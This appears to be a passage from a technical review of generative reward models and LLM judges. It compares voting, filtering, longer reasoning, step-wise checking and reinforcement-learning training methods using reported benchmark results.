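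Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the improvement. A version trained only on general instructions averaged 66.1% over four groups of benchmark items, and reinforcement learning alone raised that to 68.7%. The full recipe reached 69.9%, which fell to 67.5% when the judge did not write principles.

### Adding up and filtering judgements

Liu and colleagues combine several judgements by adding up the scores. They shuffle the answers before each sample so that no answer benefits from its position. If four judgements give answers A and B the scores (1, 5), (5, 6), (4, 8) and (7, 6), the sums are 17 and 25, so B wins. Each judgement counts in proportion to its margin, so (1, 5) counts four times as much as (5, 6). The training rule ignored margins, so it did not directly teach the judge to make them meaningful.

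A second model, the "meta reward model", can remove bad judgements before the scores are added. This scalar model reads the question, the answers and one judgement, and predicts whether the judgement is correct. The researchers trained it on judgements they had marked right or wrong against the labels. By default, it keeps the half it rates most likely to be correct. If it keeps (1, 5) and (4, 8) in the example, the sums become 5 and 13. B still wins by 8 points because the two discarded judgements had cancelled each other out.

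In one of the paper's real cases, a user asks for a JavaScript function that lists a number sequence. The two answers differ in only one line, where the first adds an extra term by mistake. One judgement found fault with both versions of the line and gave each answer 8. The other two spotted the difference and scored the answers (5, 9) and (7, 10). The totals across all three judgements are 20 and 27, which favours the correct program. The meta reward model scored the mistaken judgement −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7, so filtering would have removed the mistaken judgement.

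### How much voting gained

The table shows DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy in percent. The PPE benchmark has separate parts for human preferences and correctness, and RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. The scalar model in the top row also started from Gemma-2-27B and learned from all the training data it could use.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
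| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| One judgement, temperature 0 | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| One judgement, temperature 0.5 | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Sum of 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Only the best 1 of 32 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

The judge's score rose from 67.9% with one sample to 71.0% with 32, and to 72.8% with filtering. Eight samples produced most of the improvement, reaching 70.6%. A single judgement at temperature 0 scored 69.9%, however, so 67.9% is a low baseline. A developer who uses one judgement at temperature 0 would gain 1.1 points from 32 votes and 2.9 points from votes with filtering.

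Other judges gained less. Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise judge on the same base model, and eight votes raised its average from 67.0% to 67.6%, still slightly below the 67.8% it scored at temperature 0. A hybrid that writes critiques and then computes a score improved only from 68.5% to 68.8%, because its scores barely changed even when the critiques changed a lot. Mahan and colleagues' judges also improved with voting, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports diminishing returns from extra votes.

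The filter is itself a scalar model. When it picks a single judgement, accuracy on correctness rises to 65.2%, close to the scalar model's 66.7%, and accuracy on RMB falls to 65.2%, towards the scalar model's weak result there. The filter may be partly scoring the answers themselves rather than the quality of the reasoning about them. If so, some of the gain from 71.0% to 72.8% comes from combining a generative and a scalar model.

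Liu and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, and a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. However, the larger version was trained less, on 50,000 filtered judgements and without reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours the smaller one.

### Where the scalar model won

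The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE. Its 6.9-point lead on correctness is the more surprising result, because reasoning should help most on those tasks. Neither voting nor filtering closed the gap. On programming items the scalar model scored 68.8%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% with one judgement and 49.9% with 32. Voting doesn't help when individual judgements are no more accurate than chance. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer as a reference, its accuracy on the correctness part rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, so it could compare answers with a solution but often could not work one out itself.

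Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of questions and answers, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to examine them thoroughly. DeepSeek-GRM's critiques are fairly short. *CodeJudgeBench* also found that judges with a conventional chain of thought scored only slightly above chance when judging programs.

DeepSeek-GRM's advantage on RMB came entirely from harmlessness. It picked the most harmless of several answers 57.0% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the scalar model. The scalar model was slightly better at picking the most helpful answer, at 64.0% to 62.3%. The overall ranking is also uncertain, because the scalar model's category scores on RewardBench average 87.1%, not the 81.7% in the paper's main results, and another scalar baseline shows the reverse discrepancy. If the main results switched the two models' RewardBench scores, the scalar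 model's overall average is about 70.0%, level with a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM at temperature 0.

### Does longer thinking make a better judge?

DeepSeek's researchers also tested the company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, as a judge. It generated far more text per judgement than DeepSeek-GRM, yet averaged only 84.9% on RewardBench. They concluded that long chains of thought do not significantly improve a general reward model. Studies of judges trained to reason at length reached the opposite conclusion.

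*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers the cleanest comparison. It took versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that had learned from R1's reasoning texts and used reinforcement learning to train them to think and then name the better of two answers. The reward was +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and the roughly 420,000 training pairs contained no example rationales. The baseline was the same base models trained on the same data to answer immediately. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, with DeepSeek's two judges for comparison.

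| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no training as a judge | 97.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| 7B, answers immediately | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| 7B, thinks first | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B, answers immediately | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
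| 32B, thinks first | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

The results for each category largely agree with DeepSeek's. Thinking raised accuracy on mathematics and code by 10.5 points for the small model and 7.4 for the large one, but lowered the average over the other three categories by 0.8 and 1.4 points. R1 shows the same pattern more strongly, with excellent results in Reasoning and poor ones in Safety. R1 had no training as a judge, so its Safety results fit Jayarao and colleagues' suggestion that safety judgements depend on a specific policy. The thinking judge with 32 billion parameters, which did train on preference data, scored 90.7% in Safety.

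Thinking did improve preference judgments on PandaLM's test set, for which people wrote and compared all the answers. Agreement with the human labels rose from 70.3% to 72.9% for the small judge and from 76.7% to 78.8% for the large one. DeepSeek's result also rests on just 300 items, chosen to save money. R1 finished 0.4 points behind DeepSeek's own 236-billion-parameter judge, a difference of about one item.

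Adding voting to thinking raised accuracy further. With 16 votes, the 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 82.2% to 84.8% on RewardBench and the larger one from 91.2% to 91.9%. Extra compute helped less when the judges had to choose among eight solutions to a mathematics problem. With a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons, the small judge chose correctly 88.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.5% when it compared every pair of solutions, which takes 28 comparisons, and 88.7% in a tournament with eight votes per comparison, which takes 56.

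### One long judgement or sixteen short ones

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared longer thinking with voting, using similar compute for each. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training in long reasoning. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote ten chains of thought about each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the longest one that reached the labelled verdict. Training on the longest chains produced better judges than training on the shortest. The researchers trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of the longest chains, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts.

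The comparison judge was trained from the same Llama model on the same pairs, but it learned to write short justifications of about 100 tokens, like those of the human annotators. Each of its verdicts was decided by a vote over 16 samples. The next table gives accuracy and approximate tokens per verdict.

| Benchmark | Sixteen short judgements | One long judgement |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, same source as the training data | 80.1%, 1,600 tokens | 81.5%, 1,000 tokens |
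| HelpSteer3, related but harder | 72.2%, 1,600 tokens | 73.3%, 1,100 tokens |
| RewardBench | 81.8%, 1,600 tokens | 86.4%, 1,400 tokens |
| RM-Bench | 68.1%, 1,500 tokens | 75.1%, 1,800 tokens |

The long judgement scored higher on every test, but only slightly on the two collections of human preferences, and that slight lead disappeared when the judges also had to state how strong the preference was. The long judgement's largest leads were on RM-Bench's mathematics items (72.3% against 59.2%) and on difficult chat comparisons (77.9% against 65.6%). RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors of content and ignores style, so checking details helps, and sixteen judges who each write three sentences may all overlook the same false statement.

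The teacher could explain part of the difference, since the short judge learned from people and the long one from QwQ. To control for this, Hong and colleagues trained another judge on the explanations that QwQ writes after it has finished thinking. Even with 16 votes, which used more than 6,000 tokens, this judge reached only 79.3% on RewardBench and 68.6% on RM-Bench. Training on QwQ's explanations therefore helped much less than training on the thinking that preceded them.

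The results of these experiments still conflict mainly on difficult chat comparisons, where long thinking helped Hong and colleagues' judge but lowered the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*. The amount of training data could explain this. A judge trained on 420,000 labelled pairs may already have learned most of what matters in such comparisons, while one trained on 6,000 has to work it out each time.

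### Giving each step its own check

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) spends compute on checking a solution one step at a time rather than all at once. For each step, the reasoning model receives that step and the ones before it, then writes a separate chain of thought. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*.

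The researchers tested this on ProcessBench. Its solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so checking each step takes roughly as much compute as checking the whole solution eight times and taking a majority vote. None of the models had been trained as a judge. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Model | One check of the whole | Eight checks of the whole | Each step checked once | Each step checked eight times |
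|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step beat voting for all four models, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The final versions of the two 32-billion-parameter models also slightly outperformed an extensively trained scalar step judge with 72 billion parameters, which scored 78.3. Checking each step eight times added several more points but required about 60 chains of thought per solution.

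This is good evidence that an untrained reasoning model can be a strong judge. It doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's result with R1, because almost all the tasks were mathematics and code, where R1 also did well. The researchers got the extra tokens by asking the model more questions, without telling it to think longer about any of them. They matched compute only approximately, because they counted chains rather than tokens.

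### When more thinking stops helping

*Reward Reasoning Model* varied how many tokens its judges could use for thinking, and accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit at every model size. The paper cut off the judges' thinking at the limit, so the results show how much accuracy a judge loses when it has to stop early, but not whether a judge that has finished would benefit from continuing.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, although with models that solve mathematics problems rather than judge answers. Whenever a model produced its stop signal, they replaced the signal with the word "Wait", which made the model continue. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average thinking length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell steadily to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose and then declined for all three models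 in the study, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied. They illustrate it with answers that lie on a line and follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. The reward is a bell curve with variance $w^2$, and its peak lies at a distance $d$ from the average answer. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2q)}}{\sqrt{2\pi q}}, \qquad q = s^2 + w^2.$$

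If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, some spread helps because a few answers land near the peak. The expected reward is highest when $q = d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the typical and best answers and $q$ is the variance of the answers plus that of the reward. Beyond that point, more spread puts too many answers far from the peak on either side. With a distance of 3 and a reward variance of 1, the best variance for the answers is 8. If the typical answer is already close to the best one, extra spread only hurts. The researchers measured the variety of one model's answers after each "Wait" and found that it increased, steeply where accuracy was falling.

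This simple analogy leaves out what the model writes after each "Wait". Still, the experiment separates two meanings of "longer thinking". Hong and colleagues' judge learned to use long chains and stops on its own. Reinforcement learning shortened its chains on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800, while its accuracy stayed at 75%. The other meaning is forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped, and the evidence for that is much worse.

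### Revising a verdict

A fair test of self-revision would have a judge write a verdict, criticise it without new information, and write another. The test would then compare the revised verdict with a vote among the same number of independent judgements. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) sets a similar standard for a related task, in which a judge's critique helps another model improve its answer. If the model writes N answers and revises each one M times, the final result has to beat the best selection from N(M + 1) answers written from scratch. For a judge that revises its verdict twice, the equivalent comparison would be with a vote among three independent judgements. None of the experiments on judges described here included that comparison.

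The closest evidence again comes from Ghosal and colleagues. They compared adding "Wait" after a model has finished thinking, which makes it reconsider its conclusion without new information, with spending the same number of tokens on several independent chains and taking a majority vote. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting was up to 22% more accurate. That fits Xia and colleagues' survey, which found little or no gain from self-criticism without outside feedback. A likely reason is that a revision, unlike an independent chain, starts from the text of the earlier attempt, including its mistakes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a paper on visual puzzles, describes this risk as anchoring to early hypotheses.

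Judges that reason at length sometimes revise their assessments partway through. In one example from Hong and colleagues, a judge compares two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish. It first favours answer B because A is unfinished. It then notes that the dish typically uses a sweet soy sauce called kecap manis, which only A includes, and becomes less confident in B. The correction drew on knowledge the judge already had but had not yet used in its reasoning.

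Training can make such second thoughts more common. *Reward Reasoning Model* counted words such as "wait" in judgements and found signs of reflection in 63% of those written by its trained 32-billion-parameter judge, up from 53% for the model before that training. A judge can write such words without changing its verdict, and a changed verdict isn't necessarily better. Useful revision could explain why long chains beat votes among short ones, but long chains also contain more calculation and more attention to detail, and no experiment has separated these effects.

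DeepSeek's filter instead uses a separate model to criticise the judgement. That model was trained on judgements marked right or wrong, so it adds information the judge lacked when it wrote its verdict.

### More solutions or more checks?

Every check of a solution uses compute that could have produced another solution. When problems have short final answers, extra solutions help even without a judge, because a majority vote can pick the most common answer. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether the compute gives more correct answers when used to produce more solutions or to check them. Earlier studies had compared majority voting and judging with the same number of solutions, ignoring the compute used for checking.

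In their experiments, the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, solves the problems and checks the solutions. A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ operations for each token it writes. If it writes $S$ solutions of $T_S$ tokens and checks each one $V$ times, with $T_V$ tokens per check, the total is $2P(T_S S + T_V S V)$. Dividing by the cost of one solution gives

$$C = S(1+\lambda V), \qquad \lambda = \frac{T_V}{T_S}.$$

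Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 for fine-tuned verifiers, whose checks tend to be longer than the solutions, and to 1 for models they only prompted. With a fine-tuned verifier, writing 8 solutions and checking each 32 times takes 8 × (1 + 64) = 520 units of compute. The same amount of compute is enough for 40 solutions with 6 checks each, 104 solutions with 2 checks each, or a majority vote over 520 solutions with no checks.

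The next table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than majority voting to match majority voting's best result, and how much more it needed to reach the improvement in the last column.

| Model and problems | Compute to draw level | Compute for the improvement | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
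| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Majority voting did better than checking in every case when the budget was small. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking became the better use of additional compute only beyond that point. The exact improvements are uncertain because the tests were small. The MATH sample had 128 problems, so a 3.8% improvement is at most about five problems.

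Hard problems benefited most, with relative improvements of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. But eight solutions would include at least one correct one 83% of the time, and a good verifier could find it. AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, has many such problems for a model of Llama's size, which may be why checking nearly doubled its score there.

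For developers with enough compute to check solutions, Singhi and colleagues worked out how to divide the budget between writing solutions and checking them. With the fine-tuned Llama verifier, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. With 100 times the budget, the best split is therefore about 14 times as many solutions and about 6 times as many checks of each one. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute as the fine-tuned version to reach the same performance.

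By the formula, the reasoning verifier in *Generative Verifiers* used more compute than the scalar verifier to reach the same accuracy. It needed only about 5 solutions, compared with 32 for the scalar verifier, but it checked each of them 32 times. Even if a check is no longer than a solution, that comes to 5 × 33 = 165 units. The scalar verifier reads each solution once, which takes about as many operations as writing it, so its total is roughly 64 units.

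*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It compares reasoning judges that choose among 8 solutions with scalar judges that choose among 64. The reasoning judges' choices were better by 4.3 to 6.6% on average across seven problem sets and three solution-writing models, with similar or less total compute. On code, the scalar judges' choices got worse as the number of solutions grew, while the reasoning judges' choices kept improving.

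The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Singhi and colleagues compared checking with a majority vote, which needs no judge, and found that checking is often a less efficient use of compute. The other study compared two ways of using a judge, and found that having it reason about a few solutions may work better than having it score many without reasoning. It reports no majority vote as a baseline. Its judges were also often larger than the models that wrote the solutions, one of which had only 7 billion parameters, whereas Singhi and colleagues' models judged their own solutions.

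A later paper, *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), combines a majority vote with a judge. At full budget, letting the judge choose answers by its scores gave roughly no improvement over the vote alone. The same judge became the best selector when it could overrule the vote only with specific evidence suited to the task. Under that rule, it reached 58.2% on GSM8K and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

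Open-ended tasks don't allow a majority vote over the answers, so the realistic alternatives to a reasoning judge are a scalar reward model or a single judgement. For these tasks, the relevant comparison is from DeepSeek's experiments, where 32 judgements gained about one point over one. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge can write eight judgements in parallel with little added delay, although this still takes eight times the compute. They also say that the inefficiency of generative reward models holds back their large-scale use in reinforcement learning, where every answer the policy writes has to be judged.

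## Experiments in training judges on their own reasoning

Preference data usually records which of two answers someone preferred, but not why. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, and the training labels contain only the screenwriters' choices. A scalar reward model can learn from choices alone, but a judge that reasons also needs examples of reasoning. Experts take much longer to explain a preference than to state one.

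Many of the judges described so far learned from a stronger model's rationales, which makes it hard to tell how much the reasoning contributes. If the judge learns from its own rationales instead, only the labels add new information.

### Learning from good and bad rationales

Mahan and colleagues trained judges in three rounds using the bootstrapping procedure of the Self-Taught Reasoner. In each round, the judge wrote a rationale and a verdict for each pair of answers in a new third of the data, and a program kept the rationales whose verdicts matched the labels. The judge then trained on these rationales with the ordinary next-token loss.

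Many of the rationales that pass this filter can come from lucky guesses. Suppose a judge reasons correctly about some pairs and picks at random on the rest. If it is right 68% of the time, it reasons correctly about 36% of the pairs and guesses right on another 32%, so almost half of the rationales it trains on come from guesses.

The filter also throws away the failures, which could show the judge what to avoid. Mahan and colleagues therefore tried a second version. It matches a rationale that reached the right verdict, $v^{+}$, with one that reached the wrong verdict about the same answers, $v^{-}$, and trains on both with direct preference optimisation:

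$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(v^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(v^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question with its two answers, $\pi$ is the probability the judge assigns to a whole rationale and verdict, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy of the model. Mahan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good rationale and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22.

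### Results on general questions

All of Mahan and colleagues' models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first dataset, UltraFeedback, has 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, with preferences supplied by an AI model. The researchers tested each judge on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which differs from the training data. Judges that reasoned took a majority vote over 32 rationales.

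| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.25% | 60.60% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.75% | 75.18% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained on good rationales | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Trained on good and bad rationales | 73.9% | 81.9% |

Prompting the untrained model to reason raised its accuracy by about 15 points on both tests. Training it to give verdicts without reasoning raised accuracy on UltraFeedback even more, to the level of a scalar reward model. Much of the gain from prompting therefore seems to reflect how badly an untrained chat model does when it must answer immediately.

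Training on good rationales alone barely helped. The RewardBench result is even weaker than it looks, because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 77.8% for the untrained judge. When bad rationales were added to the training, the judge matched the scalar model on UltraFeedback and outperformed every other model on RewardBench.

The reasoning judge's 3-point lead over the verdict-only judge on RewardBench came mostly from safety questions, where the reasoning judge scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. The lead also depended on voting across many rationales. In a round-by-round breakdown, the final judge scored 82.6% with 32 rationales, slightly above the main result, but only 79.2% with one, which is about as accurate as the verdict-only judge.

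### Results on reasoning problems

The second dataset, UltraInteract, contains attempts at problems in mathematics, code and logic. The scalar and verdict-only models reached about 94% accuracy on held-out pairs. The judge trained on good and bad rationales reached 90.2%, up from 68.8% before training. Training on good rationales alone worked better here than on UltraFeedback, raising accuracy to 80.1%.

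The order reversed on RewardBench's mathematics and code items. The judge trained on both kinds of rationale scored 87.2%, the untrained reasoning judge 76.6% and the verdict-only judge 70.8%. The scalar model scored below chance, so the patterns it had learned from UltraInteract led to wrong choices on new problems. On RewardBench's other categories, training lowered the reasoning judge's score only slightly, from 78.0% to 75.0%.

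This is the experiment's best evidence that reasoning helps. A model that outputs only a verdict can do well by learning cues specific to the dataset. A judge that works through each problem seems to depend less on those cues, although it still lost 4 points on the kind of data it was trained on.

### Rationales from other sources

Mahan and colleagues also told a model which answer was better, asked it to explain why, and trained a judge on the explanations. This judge matched the best reasoning judge on both datasets, with 73.2% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 90.8% on UltraInteract. But its accuracy on RewardBench fell with every round of training, from 75.8% to 69.5% with UltraFeedback data and from 68.6% to 58.2% with UltraInteract data.

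In another test, a stronger model supplied the rationales for the first round, and the judge wrote its own after that. The table shows accuracy after each of the three rounds. All these judges trained only on good rationales.

| First rationales written by | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6 | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4 |
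| GPT-4 | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7 | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3 |

Training on GPT-4's rationales at first made the judge worse than it had been before training. Training a judge on them in every round did not help either, and it finished at 62.6% and 70.5%. But the judge that started with GPT-4's rationales and then trained for two rounds on its own finished ahead of the other two.

Mahan and colleagues hypothesize that the borrowed rationales were too unlike what the judge would have written. The judge could learn to imitate them on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it would write something different, and the training would no longer apply. The recovery after GPT-4's rationales fits this explanation, but the results with Llama-3.1-70B don't, because that judge lost 14 points on RewardBench over the two rounds when it wrote its own rationales.

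Training on rationales written with the answer in view may also have failed because of the training settings. The judge trained on them had a learning rate 20 times that of the other models in the comparison. Larger updates can make a model forget more of what it knew, which would also hurt its performance most on unfamiliar questions.

### Training without human preference labels

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels that bootstrapping still needs with pairs of answers built so that one was worse. They started from 20,582 chatbot requests that a language model had classed as requiring reasoning. A model answered each request normally, then wrote a related but different request and a good answer to that one. If the original request asked about the causes of the First World War, the altered version might ask about its consequences. The second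 answer reads well but doesn't address the original request, so it counts as the worse of the two. After one round of training, the judge scored 83.8% on RewardBench with this method, compared with 80.7% when a model was asked directly for a bad answer.

The judge wrote 15 judgements of each pair, and the researchers kept one of the correct ones at random. A judge that guessed would almost certainly be right at least once in 15 attempts, so this filter removed only pairs that the judge consistently got wrong. They also balanced the training set so that the better response came first as often as second. Every round started from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so only the training examples improved between rounds.

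Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after the first round and 88.3% after the fifth. Most of the improvement was in difficult chat comparisons (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%). Accuracy on mathematics and code rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%. The same procedure with 10,000 human annotations reached 87.0% after four rounds. A scalar model based on Llama-3-70B and trained on the same annotations scored 88.8%.

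The judge was only partly self-taught. A different model, Mixtral, wrote the judgements for the first round, and that round accounts for 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained. The starting model had also learned a good deal about human preferences during its training as an assistant, and Wang and colleagues say their method depends on such a model.

Agreement with people improved much less than accuracy on RewardBench did. On MT-Bench, where people chose between chatbots' answers, agreement rose by 1.1 points to 78.9%. On another set of human ratings, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. A judge trained on the artificial pairs learns to notice when an answer misses the question, but this may help with few of the comparisons that people find close.

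The method resembles the version that barely helped Mahan and colleagues' judge on UltraFeedback. It might have worked better for Wang and colleagues because their model was almost nine times as large, most of its labels were correct by design, and it got many attempts at each pair. They did not train a verdict-only judge on the same pairs, so the gain could come from the pairs as well as from the reasoning about them.

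### Making the verdict the reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes bootstrapping as a precursor to reinforcement learning of reasoning. Both methods generate several attempts, evaluate them and make the successful ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, however, the judge keeps writing new rationales as training changes it, and it also learns from failed attempts.

Two projects applied this to judges, using a reward that a program can check, much like the rule that trained DeepSeek-GRM. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a verdict 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise, and *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 or −1. Neither rewarded the rationale directly, so training made a rationale more probable only because it led to the right verdict.

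Both projects used group relative policy optimisation. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, five in J1 and seven in RM-R1, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes judgements with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If three of five judgements are right and earn 1, each right one has an $A_i$ of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the judge learns nothing from that pair.

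The formula gives the same values whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or +1 and −1. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two schemes on six tests, and three of the scores hardly changed. Penalising wrong verdicts lowered the score on RM-Bench by 2.6 points, raised the score on a test with only 350 pairs by 2.9 and lowered the score on a test with only 205 pairs by 6.3. If J1's software normalises rewards in this way, these differences show how much results can vary by chance or through details such as how a program treats missing verdicts.

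### Why failures help

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for including failures. Suppose a judge can follow either a sound rule or a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. Let the two disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases that pass the filter and a larger share $\eta$ of those that fail it. If a fraction $\alpha$ of cases pass, the share of disagreements overall is

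$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\eta.$$

This is always greater than $\varepsilon$. If 70% of cases pass, and the disagreement is 5% among those and 30% among the failures, the overall share is 12.5%. Giving up the shortcut can improve a judge by 5 points if it imitates only the successes, and by 12.5 points if it learns from every case. The proof compares how strongly each kind of training discourages the shortcut, but does not guarantee that the judge will find the sound rule.

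Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts also cannot remove a shortcut that always agrees with the labels. Chen and colleagues found such a shortcut in their own data, in one part of a widely used preference collection where every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A judge could have earned the maximum reward there just by checking for the marker, so they deleted that part, about 30% of the collection.

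### What J1 gained from reinforcement learning

J1 learned from 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. In 17,000 of them, the worse answer was written for an altered version of the request, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The other 5,000 each contained a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that, like J1, reasons before giving its verdict, had learned from the same pairs through two rounds of direct preference optimisation, so the two judges can be used to compare training methods.

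| Judge | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4% | 54.7% | 69.5% | 54.0% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5% | 53.0% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| J1 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9% | 65.7% | 85.4% | 69.5% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6% | 70.2% | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% | 82.7% |

At 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning was clearly better than the earlier method, which had made the judge slightly worse than the untrained model on both parts of PPE. At 70 billion, the two methods performed similarly. The large J1 gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preferences, so training on artificial pairs again did little to help the judge predict what people prefer.

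Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck its conclusions. Its training prompt already included instructions to list criteria and, where helpful, write a reference answer, so J1 did not develop all of these habits unprompted. Reinforcement learning may still have improved them.

### Verdicts that depend on the order

A judge can reach the right verdict just because the better answer came first. Whitehouse and colleagues tried several remedies with the 8-billion-parameter version of J1, including training on every pair in both orders and rewarding the judge only if it was right in both.

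They also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. No labels exist for such scores, so the judge earned its reward if it gave the better answer the higher score. The table gives results on the correctness part of PPE. The last column shows changed verdicts for pairwise judges and ties for the pointwise judge, and the average counts a tie as half a success.

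| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Changed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, one order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, reward only if right in both | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | 58.5% | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Showing both orders in training made almost no difference. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate on average. The pointwise judge was also more consistent but no more accurate, and its large lead in the middle column comes from having few ties. Consistency is still useful because a developer who runs the judge in both orders gets a usable verdict more often. Averaging 32 scores raised the pointwise judge from 53.8% to 60.7%, partly because averages rarely tie.

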